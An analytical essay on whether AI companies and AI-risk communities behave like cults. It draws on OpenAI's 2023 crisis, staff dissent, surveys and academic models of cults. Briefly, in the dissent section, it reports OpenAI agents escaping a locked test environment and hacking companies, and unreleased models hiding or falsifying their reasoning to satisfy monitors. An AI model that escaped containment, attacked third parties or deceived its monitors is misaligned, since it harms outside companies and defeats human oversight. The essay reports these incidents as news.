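RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions that Sam Altman has compared starting a technology company to starting a religion. He made the comparison in a 2013 blog post, when he was a start-up investor, writing that the most successful founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion" and that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. He was describing ambitious start-ups in general, but the description fits OpenAI, which he and others founded in 2015 to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Altman also made a visible sacrifice, telling the US Senate in May 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it.

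The journalist Karen Hao has reported on rituals at OpenAI. At its 2022 holiday party, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" At a retreat for senior staff, he burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI working against human interests. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao quotes a researcher who said that some colleagues literally expected AGI to bring about a rapture.

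Rituals like these are weak evidence of uncritical belief. Sales teams chant too, and people at parties join in with things they would find embarrassing at work. The effigy also represented a danger that OpenAI's staff might create, so burning it suggests they recognized that the company could do wrong. Less than a year after he led the chant, Sutskever helped to remove Altman, so enthusiasm for AGI evidently did not require loyalty to him.

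The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Its authority to do so was rule-based, since OpenAI had placed its business under a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to its mission and could dismiss the chief executive. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. They said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft. Even Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, signed and said he regretted it. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

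The employees' support for Altman against the board may have owed something to his charisma, but they also had a great deal of money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, about three times its $29 billion valuation from earlier that year. The sale would probably collapse if Altman and most of the staff left, so even an employee who thought him an ordinary manager had good reason to sign the letter.

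Employees may also have signed the letter for reasons other than money or devotion. The board gave no examples of what Altman had concealed, and the letter accused it of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". A reasonable person could agree with that criticism without revering Altman. Others may have signed because everyone else was doing so. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in 2024 that staff had believed the company would fall apart without him, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

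Separating these motives would require comparing employees who held many shares with those who held few. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it would include few refusals because more than nine in ten employees signed. People's later actions are more informative. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and one of the first to sign, left in September 2024 and founded a rival company. Sutskever had already left to found another. People devoted to a leader do not usually leave within a year to compete with him, so the letter looks more like an emergency alliance than an act of devotion.

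### Dissent since 2023

OpenAI's employees have since faced conflicts between loyalty to the mission and loyalty to the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there on how to govern advanced AI until he left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready to handle it, and described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. The value of employees' shares can explain much about the 2023 letter, but not his refusal. OpenAI later dropped the demand.

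Dissent became more common in 2026 after several alarming disclosures, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

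A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next.

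Employees who signed the statement were agreeing with management, at least in part, rather than revolting against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other senior executives signed it too. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI as also supporting the development of such tools. Employees who signed in 2023 were also partly siding with management, since they were supporting a chief executive who stood a good chance of coming back. Neither list shows how many people would have signed if their bosses had objected. The statement does show that people can believe deeply in what they are building and still want someone outside the company to be able to slow it down.

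#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

People can lose their jobs for disagreeing, though outsiders can't yet tell whether that happened in the best-known case. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which gives both sides' accounts, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

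Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about their dismissal would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

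A company may have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, especially when its models can help hackers. But it could also use a vague rule about secrets to remove critics. To tell which happened here, outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages, and know how OpenAI had treated employees who shared similar material for other reasons. Until OpenAI says more precisely what the researchers did, outsiders have little basis for believing either side over the other.

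#### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. They said some models had hidden their reasoning or given false accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

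OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe. Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what most of the staff think, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. Still, their accounts are evidence against the idea that AI companies are full of people who believe whatever the founder tells them.

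Like their bosses, these critics believe the models are extraordinarily powerful. They would not fear losing control of the models if they thought them overrated. An AI company could therefore have much open argument about its leaders and almost none about how far AI will advance.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's researchers have measured how widely its staff share such expectations. In August 2026 they put much the same questions to employees and the American public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also think AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to PyTorchKR's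 Korean-language summary (2026).

When nine in ten people in a company agree about something that divides the public, they may know more than the public does. They may also have joined because they already believed it, or have come to believe it because their colleagues do. These explanations can all be partly true. Knowledge is a reason for outsiders to take the staff's view seriously, but agreement that comes from recruitment or peer pressure is little more evidence than one employee's opinion.

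#### Insight

Anthropic's staff have more experience with AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of US adults said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The researchers think this difference in experience explains the gap more than any difference in economic theory does. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Some staff had presumably also seen what unreleased models could do.

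Events since August support the staff's view. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. This is not exactly what the survey asked about, since mathematics has no Nobel Prize and a proof needs no laboratory. But it makes the staff's expectation, which most of the public rejected, look moderate.

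But insight about AI does not carry over to every subject. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, according to PyTorchKR. The US economy usually grows 2% or 3% a year. Whether faster work on a computer leads to 17% growth depends on factories, planning permission and consumers, and AI engineers have no special knowledge of these.

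#### Selection

People who expect little from AI seldom apply to work at an AI company. The odds of expecting a Nobel-level discovery are 39 to 61 (about 0.64) among US adults and 91 to 9 (about 10) among Anthropic staff. If this selection effect explained the whole gap and working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind, people with this expectation would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up among the respondents. That ratio is large, but the company does not recruit from the whole population. If 75% of qualified engineers already had the expectation (an invented figure), the ratio would have to be only about 3.4.

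Anthropic also selects for motive. According to *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026), Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, and the company now asks candidates a blunt question about money. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that he also wants recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He said that a rival "gets really sick of it" after hearing this five times. These explanations may push rivals to improve, but people who explain a choice to others also tend to become more attached to it.

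Selection continues after people are hired, because doubters are more likely to leave. Suppose 80 of 100 employees share a belief. If half the doubters resign, the share of believers rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody has changed their mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who helped found the field of AI safety, calls this *evaporative cooling*, because a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. He meant it as a warning to groups that are glad to see their critics leave.

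#### Conformity

People also adopt the views of those around them. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer aloud. They went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, and far less often when they could write their answers privately. Colleagues who talk about AI all day could have a similar effect on one another, especially when they discuss predictions for 2030 that nobody can check yet.

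EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports an investor's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. If that rough figure is right, most staff have had little time to conform, and their agreement probably has more to do with who joins the company than with years of working together. However, recruits who are keen to fit in can change their views quickly.

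A better study would ask people the same question when they apply and a year later, including applicants who turned the job down. It would also compare staff who work with unreleased models with colleagues who don't, such as accountants. If those with access were more optimistic, that would suggest their optimism comes from what they have seen. If the accountants were just as optimistic as the researchers, the accountants' optimism would probably come from who joins the company or from the influence of colleagues. The accountants might still be right to trust the researchers, but outsiders shouldn't count the two groups' views as independent evidence.

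### The cult charge in the argument over AI's future

Critics also accuse people outside the AI companies of cult-like belief. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult". Other critics see quasi-religious belief in people who, like Andreessen, want to build AI as fast as possible. The best-known academic critique criticizes both groups.

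*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) argues that the race to build AGI grew out of seven related ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, the first four look forward to humans using technology to transcend their limits and spread through space. Rationalism is a movement to improve reasoning that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong, while longtermism gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. The paper is by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to lead research on AI ethics at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. They trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it leads people to neglect harm to the living for the sake of an imagined utopia.

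Critics reply that the label treats people who disagree with one another as a single movement. James Hughes, a transhumanist on the political left, and Eli Sennesh compared the argument to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that it leaves out left-wing futurists. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in the magazine *Asterisk*. These objections have force, because some people the label covers want to ban the technology that others it covers are racing to build. An idea's origins also do not show whether it is true. Modern statistics, for example, owes a great deal to eugenicists too.

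Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose, but a system meant to do anything has no such purpose to test it for. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trust an AI system only as far as the evidence supports, though they can still test a general system on particular tasks and trust it with those.

Accelerationists also use religious language. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its founders wrote that it aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards greater intelligence. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen lists "patron saints" and enemies, and says that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was held back. Much of this is provocation. But someone who thinks that slowing AI amounts to murder faces the same pressure as someone who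 thinks that building it will kill everyone, because to both of them a small doubt seems to put countless lives at risk.

Both camps also have financial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, while many AI safety researchers rely on a few donors who share their fears. Neither camp as a whole has much control over its members. Anyone can stop reading LessWrong or remove "e/acc" from their profile, and most would lose only some friends. Small groups whose members live or work together are more comparable to cults.

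#### Yudkowsky on causes and cults

Yudkowsky wrote about the problem long before most of his critics did. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), he argues that every group with a purpose, however good, tends to drift towards conformity and hostility to outsiders. He compares this to heat leaking into a refrigerator, which stays cold only as long as its motor runs. He therefore thinks it is more useful to ask how hard a group works to avoid becoming a cult than to ask whether it is one. That is good advice, although effort is hard to measure and a group can take pride in its self-criticism without ever changing its views.

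In *Cultish Countercultishness*, from the same year, Yudkowsky criticises people who nervously ask for reassurance that a group isn't a cult. They tend to compare superficial features, such as strange beliefs, when they should examine the reasons for those beliefs. People who first proposed flying to the Moon had strange beliefs too. He is right that an unusual claim about AI deserves an answer on its merits. But a group can have true beliefs and still exploit its members, so one also has to look at how it treats people who disagree or want to leave.

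#### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, founded by Geoff Anders in 2011, shows how that can go wrong. Its members, many of whom had ties to the rationalist and effective altruist movements, studied psychology, hoping to make people capable enough to solve the world's largest problems. Several dozen worked together in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many shared homes. The original organisation broke up in 2019, and a smaller one has kept the name.

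In 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an account of her time at Leverage. She described long sessions in which members examined one another's minds, often with someone who had power over their work, and said that some came to fear that colleagues had harmed them with mental "demons". Members believed that they might be the only people with a workable plan to save the world. She said it took her years to recover. An inquiry that Leverage commissioned reported in 2022 that members' experiences had ranged from very bad to very good. The inquiry was not independent of Leverage, and Curzi's is one person's account. The two are compatible, since a group can help most of its members and still badly harm a few who have lost the ability to say no.

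#### The Zizians

Journalists and critics call a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota the "Zizians". LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on the dangers of AI, but fell out with the rationalist organisations there. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a masked protest outside a rationalist event. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) describes the group as cultlike and linked to six deaths. Several of these links are allegations, and one of the dead was a group member whom a landlord shot during a fight in 2022.

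The courts have settled little. As of November 2026, LaSota was due to represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland that does not concern any of the deaths. In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut is accused of killing the border patrol agent David Maland after a traffic stop in January 2025, and could face the death penalty. A hearing in September 2026 was the first in more than a year, and the judge complained about slow progress (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's lawyers say there are reasons to question the accuracy of law enforcement officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*).

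A handful of people who broke with the rationalist community are poor evidence about the thousands who stayed, even if every allegation proves true. Members of the community were among the first to warn others about LaSota. But the community has produced more than one such group, and in 2025 Brennan, who defends it against the TESCREAL critique, examined why. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky's writings seem to promise that people who learn to think well will become extraordinarily effective and help save the world. Readers who find only ordinary people at the meetings may then follow someone who claims to have the real method. Groups did worst when members lived and worked together and saw few outsiders. Belief in AI risk alone was not enough to produce such groups, since many more people hold it and lead unremarkable lives.

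### When predictions fail

When a movement makes predictions about AI, outsiders can see whether its members respond to evidence. For decades, readers of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) have assumed that true believers do not. The book, by the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group in the Chicago area around Dorothy Martin. She said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue the faithful. The researchers and their assistants joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when neither flood nor saucer came, the members who had waited together grew more committed and began seeking converts, though they had previously avoided publicity.

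Festinger explained this with his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can ease the discomfort by admitting a terrible mistake, or by finding an excuse for the prophecy and persuading others to accept it. He expected the second response only if the believer had made a commitment that was hard to undo, the prophecy had clearly failed, and other believers were there to support them.

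Thomas Kelly challenged this story in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), after reading Festinger's newly opened papers. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date, and that most members soon gave up their belief and stopped recruiting, though Martin continued to claim for decades that she received messages from space. He also found that the researchers had influenced the people they were observing. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and his words affected what members did on the crucial night. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. Because the observers helped to produce the behaviour they reported, the case can no longer serve as the standard example of how believers behave.

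Other evidence already suggested that Festinger's pattern was not typical. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Christian group whose members had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They kept their faith when the war didn't come, but didn't try to win converts. AI forecasters who miss a date therefore won't necessarily believe more strongly.

#### How AI forecasters have revised their dates

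Many forecasters have changed their estimates of when AI will surpass humans, some to earlier dates and some to later ones. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, after ChatGPT's release, the date was 2047. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, in April 2025, his own median estimate had already moved to 2028. In November 2025 he put it at around 2030. In early 2026, after faster progress than they had expected, the group moved its estimates to earlier dates.

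Such changes can be reasonable, although sceptics sometimes treat them as a prophet's excuses. Weather forecasters also revise their estimates as a storm approaches, without losing credibility. Revisions in both directions, with published reasons, look more like a response to evidence. A date that always stayed the same distance away, or only moved in the direction that saved the theory, would be suspicious. Kokotajlo also gives dates, which makes his forecasts easier to test. Andreessen's promise that AI will save the world and Yudkowsky's warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone have no deadlines, so neither can fail in the way that Martin's flood prediction did.

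Company leaders' predictions need the same scrutiny. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Fifteen months later, according to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. The share was presumably lower elsewhere, so Amodei had the date wrong. But someone who had ignored the prediction and expected little to change would have been more wrong.

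Sceptical forecasters have also been wrong. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave 2.3%. Two companies' models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected slower change, had put it at 8%. Since Yudkowsky's estimate was at least twice Christiano's, the result is some evidence in his favour, but it could easily be luck.

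Yudkowsky's older predictions did much worse. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), posted on a forum for effective altruists, the researcher Ben Garfinkel recalled that around 1999 Yudkowsky had thought nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity by about 2010. A couple of years later, Yudkowsky had thought his own small team might well build a transformative AI within the decade. Yudkowsky objected that it was unfair to hold against him views from around age twenty that he had long since repudiated. Garfinkel complained that many readers gave Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other people who had thought about the question just as carefully. He was not telling anyone to ignore Yudkowsky, who had worried about AI well before most experts did.

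## How scholars identify cults, and why they disagree

People have called both the AI safety movement and its opponents cults, usually without defining the word. Researchers have argued about its meaning for decades, sometimes as expert witnesses on opposite sides of a court case. Psychiatrists, psychologists and former members have listed the methods that cults use to control people. Sociologists of religion have mostly replied that these methods work badly, that ordinary institutions use many of them too, and that the word "cult" mainly expresses disapproval.

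### Lifton's eight features

The best-known list of features used to identify cults comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, he interviewed 40 people who had left China after going through "thought reform", the Communist programme for replacing people's beliefs. Twenty-five were Westerners, most of them former prisoners. The other 15 were Chinese, and many had studied at "revolutionary colleges". *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes eight features of these prisons and colleges.

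- Milieu control is control over what people hear, read and say, and eventually over what they tell themselves. Prisoners shared cells with others who watched them and reported on them.
- Mystical manipulation means provoking feelings and behaviour that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose. The colleges first encouraged new students to speak freely in a friendly atmosphere, and later made them answer for what they had said.
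- The demand for purity divides the world into good and evil and requires people to reform themselves without end. Students searched themselves and one another for faults such as "individualism".
- The cult of confession requires people to expose everything about themselves, including crimes they did not commit. One imprisoned priest confessed to espionage that he had made up.
- The "sacred science" treats a doctrine as both holy and scientifically proven. A student who questioned Marxism was therefore unscientific as well as disloyal.
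- Loading the language replaces thought with stock phrases. The phrase "bourgeois mentality" was enough to dismiss a student's wish to explore other ideas.
- Doctrine over person makes people reinterpret their own experience to fit the doctrine. A French doctor came to describe ordinary conversations with friends as spying.
- The dispensing of existence means deciding who has a right to exist. The authorities divided the population into "the people" and "reactionaries", and prisoners could hope to rejoin the people only by reforming.

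Lifton offered the list as a way to judge any environment, but he warned against "facile comparisons". He wrote that no environment has all eight features in full, and that many moderate environments have some of them. He also thought an environment could come close to totalism, his word for this all-embracing control, and still do people good if it left other paths open to them.

The prisoners Lifton studied had no choice. Interrogators kept some of them in chains, yet few of the Westerners held on to their new beliefs for long after they left China. That counts against the popular idea that brainwashing changes people permanently. Studying captives also leaves a gap in the argument about cults, because most people who join a religious group do so freely. Lifton nevertheless applied his findings to cults in a preface he added to *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* decades later.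 He acknowledged that the word "cult" had become somewhat pejorative, but used it for groups with a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, patterns of thought reform, and manipulation from above.

### Lalich's bounded choice

In March 1997, 39 members of the group Heaven's Gate killed themselves in a California mansion, although nobody was holding them there. They expected to wake up aboard a spacecraft. The sociologist Janja Lalich, who had once belonged to a far-left party she came to regard as a cult, wanted to explain how such an act could seem reasonable to the people who did it. *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) identifies four interlocking parts of such groups.

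- Charismatic authority is the emotional bond that makes a leader's demands seem legitimate. The leaders of Heaven's Gate, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, stayed out of sight for long periods, which made their followers more eager to see them.
- A transcendent belief system explains the past, present and future and gives members a recipe for salvation. Followers had to overcome human habits and emotions to qualify for a place on the spaceship.
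- Systems of control are the open rules. Heaven's Gate had one for the diameter of a breakfast pancake, and at one time members reported to a central post every 12 minutes.
- Systems of influence are the pressures that members put on one another by example and criticism. Followers constantly asked themselves what their "Older Member", meaning Applewhite or Nettles, would have them do.

Together these parts can form what Lalich calls a self-sealing system, in which every event seems to confirm the doctrine. The leaders first taught that their enemies would kill them and that a spaceship would collect them three and a half days later. When neither happened, the group kept waiting, and by 1994 it was announcing that members might have to shed their bodies before the spaceship collected them. A few years later, the group no longer considered suicide to be dying.

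The term "bounded choice" builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people choose sensibly among the options they can see. When Applewhite decided to die, followers who could not imagine life outside the group saw only two options, to die with him or to stay behind on a planet they had learned to despise.

Lalich's model fits Heaven's Gate well, but she built it from that group and her former party, so the fit doesn't test the model. She also goes too far when she concludes that a truly devoted member has no choice beyond what the group allows. By her own account, at least half of the followers left soon after the leaders imposed strict rules in 1976, and one man came and went over many years. Some of the devotion that Lalich attributes to the system may therefore be due to the loss of the group's doubters, an effect called evaporative cooling.

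### Hassan's BITE model

In 1974 three women befriended Steven Hassan, a 19-year-old student in New York, without telling him that they belonged to the Unification Church. Within two weeks he believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. By his account he worked at least 18 hours a day without pay, until he fell asleep at the wheel of a van and hit a truck. While he was recovering, his family brought in former members to argue with him, and he left the church. He has campaigned against such groups ever since. His BITE model sorts the groups' methods into four kinds.

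- Behaviour control covers sleep, food, clothing, sex and how members spend their time.
- Information control includes lying to recruits, keeping facts from members and encouraging them to spy on one another.
- Thought control includes teaching members to divide the world into "us" and "them", and punishing critical questions.
- Emotional control works through guilt, alternating praise and blame, and fear of what will happen to anyone who leaves.

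A group does not have to use every method on the list. Freedom of Mind's *BITE model* (2023), a summary from Hassan's own organisation, treats deception, distrust of critics and fear of leaving as universal.

In *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, Hassan (2021) tested the model with an online survey of 1,044 people. He recruited them through his websites, his social media pages and forums for former members of groups such as the Jehovah's Witnesses. About 83% said they had left a "high-control group", and 4% said they were current members. They rated 132 statements, such as "I felt pressure to obey even when I disagreed with the rules", from "never" to "always".

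Hassan then used a statistical method that looks for answers that rise and fall together. He found one main pattern, which accounted for 35% of the variation, and named it "authoritarian control". People who reported one kind of control also tended to report the others, which gives some support to the idea that the methods go together. But four separate kinds of control should have produced four patterns, so the result weakens the case for that division. A single pattern could also appear because people who are angry with a group rate it badly on everything.

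Hassan also reports a reliability score of 0.98 out of 1, which sounds more impressive than it is. The score, called Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of questions. In its standard form it is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between the answers to any two of them. With 132 questions, a weak average correlation of 0.1 would already give a score of 0.94. A high alpha means that the questions measure something consistently, but it doesn't reveal what.

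To show that the scale can identify a cult, someone would have to give it to people in demanding but generally respected groups, such as armies and convents, and see whether their scores differ from those of cult members. Hassan has not done this, and he admits that his respondents may have known the model beforehand and that his results may not apply to other people. In *The Truth, Please, About Steven Hassan. 2. Cults, Cults Everywhere*, Massimo Introvigne argues that Hassan uses the model to discredit views he dislikes. Introvigne has long opposed the whole idea of mind control, but Hassan has applied the model to Donald Trump's supporters, and a list of 132 items makes it easy to find some that fit.

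### What Barker found at the workshops

The British sociologist Eileen Barker tested whether the Unification Church could take over people's minds. If it could, most people who spent a weekend with it should have joined. She took part in the church's activities, and in 1978 and 1979 she gave questionnaires to three groups, which Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists as 224 British members, 217 people attending workshops and 1,621 people who had applied to attend one in the London area. This let her compare people who joined with people who had heard the same lectures but did not join.

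In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) considers mind control an inadequate explanation of why people belonged, because about 90% of those who attended a workshop did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years.

Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, found much the same in a separate American study, which followed people through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and only 9% eventually joined. Those who joined did not hold the church's beliefs any more strongly than the people who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. These ties seem to have mattered more than doubts about doctrine in people's decisions to leave.

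These results rule out a technique that works on almost everyone, but not one that works on a few people, and one in ten is a high rate for an organisation that asks people to give up their careers. The results also provide little evidence about whether recruiters were honest, and people have a right to know who is making them an offer even when they are free to refuse it. According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), 18% of American members admitted that they had not known they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined.

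Barker also objects that writers who believed in brainwashing rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former ones, especially those who had been "deprogrammed". In the 1970s and 1980s, deprogramming often meant that relatives hired people to seize a member and hold them until they renounced the group. Several studies found that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups much more harshly than people who had left on their own. Barker also criticises her fellow sociologists for seldom using control groups, and for offering so many reasons for joining that a reader may wonder why every young adult hasn't joined.

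#### What the word does

The word "cult" can also do harm before anyone has looked at the evidence. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Two months later a researcher asked residents of Washington, DC, for their opinions of several religious movements, one of which he had invented. Barker recounts that one in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group and more than a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it. Nearly a third were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families.

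After Jonestown, newspapers also began to write about very different movements as if they were alike. Yet anti-cult campaigners had not mentioned Jones's group in their literature before the deaths. The label "cult" is a poor guide to danger, because people will apply it to a group that doesn't exist and campaigners had not applied it to the most lethal one.

### The report that the psychologists rejected

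Both sides have claimed the support of the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. In 1983 it asked a task force to examine deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who often testified in court against new religious movements, led the task force. The board that had commissioned the task force's report first saw it in the autumn of 1986, and its members mostly thought it was good, according to a staff memo (Thomas, 1986, *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*).

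Two outside reviewers criticized the report. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa wrote that the term "brainwashing" explains nothing, and compared some of the report's stories to those in a tabloid. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut objected that the field had no good data and that the report had not shown that cults harm a significant share of their members. The board rejected the report in May 1987. The American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987) says that the report lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach.

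Opponents of the mind-control theory have often cited this as a verdict on the theory itself. Introvigne, for example, wrote in 1997 that the association had officially declared such theories unscientific. Amitrani and Di Marzio spent two months looking for the memo, and report in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (2000) that it ends with a statement that the board did not have enough information to take a position. They also report that a copy produced in one legal case lacked this sentence, apparently because of the photocopying.

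The American Psychological Association endorsed neither Singer's position nor that of her critics. In February 1987 it signed a court brief which said that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion as applied to new religions. It withdrew from the case that spring after a narrow vote. In a 1989 statement, it explained that it had withdrawn for procedural reasons, since the task force's report was still pending, and that it had never found the brief inaccurate. It did decide that the task force's report was badly argued, and the reviews give good reasons for that.

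### Replies from former members and from research on coercive control

Barker's figures are about recruitment, but some defenders of the brainwashing theory care more about what keeps people in. Hassan cites the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who argued in 1998 that researchers should study what members stand to lose by leaving. Leaving can mean losing a job or never seeing one's children again. Members may also fear consequences that exist only in their minds, such as going mad or losing salvation. The high turnover that Barker found suggests that the Unification Church did not hold most people this way, though it may have held a few.

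The same point is clearer in research on domestic abuse. In *Coercive Control* (2007), the American scholar Evan Stark argued that police often missed the worst abuse because they looked for separate assaults and overlooked a pattern of isolation, surveillance and petty rules. Most people who go on a first date with a controlling man never move in with him, but he can still seriously harm a woman who does. In 2015 controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative became a crime in England and Wales. Courts can apply this law without a theory of how one mind takes over another, because they judge what the accused did and how seriously it affected the victim.

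Former members also object to sociologists discounting their testimony. Angry people may exaggerate, but many of their claims are specific. The New York Review of Books describes the account of Chris Edwards, who joined the Unification Church in California and said that another member listened in when he phoned home. His later deprogramming may have changed how he felt about the eavesdropping, but it hardly explains why he reported it. Current members also have reasons to distort their accounts, especially if the group punishes complaints.

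Few people now leave cults through deprogramming. In Hassan's survey, fewer than 2% of former members said they had left through a counselling intervention, while 40% had become disillusioned and 28% had found information on the internet. This makes their testimony harder to dismiss as something a deprogrammer taught them. It also poses a problem for Hassan, because it means that many people in groups he considers controlling reasoned for themselves and left.

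### Conduct that both sides can judge

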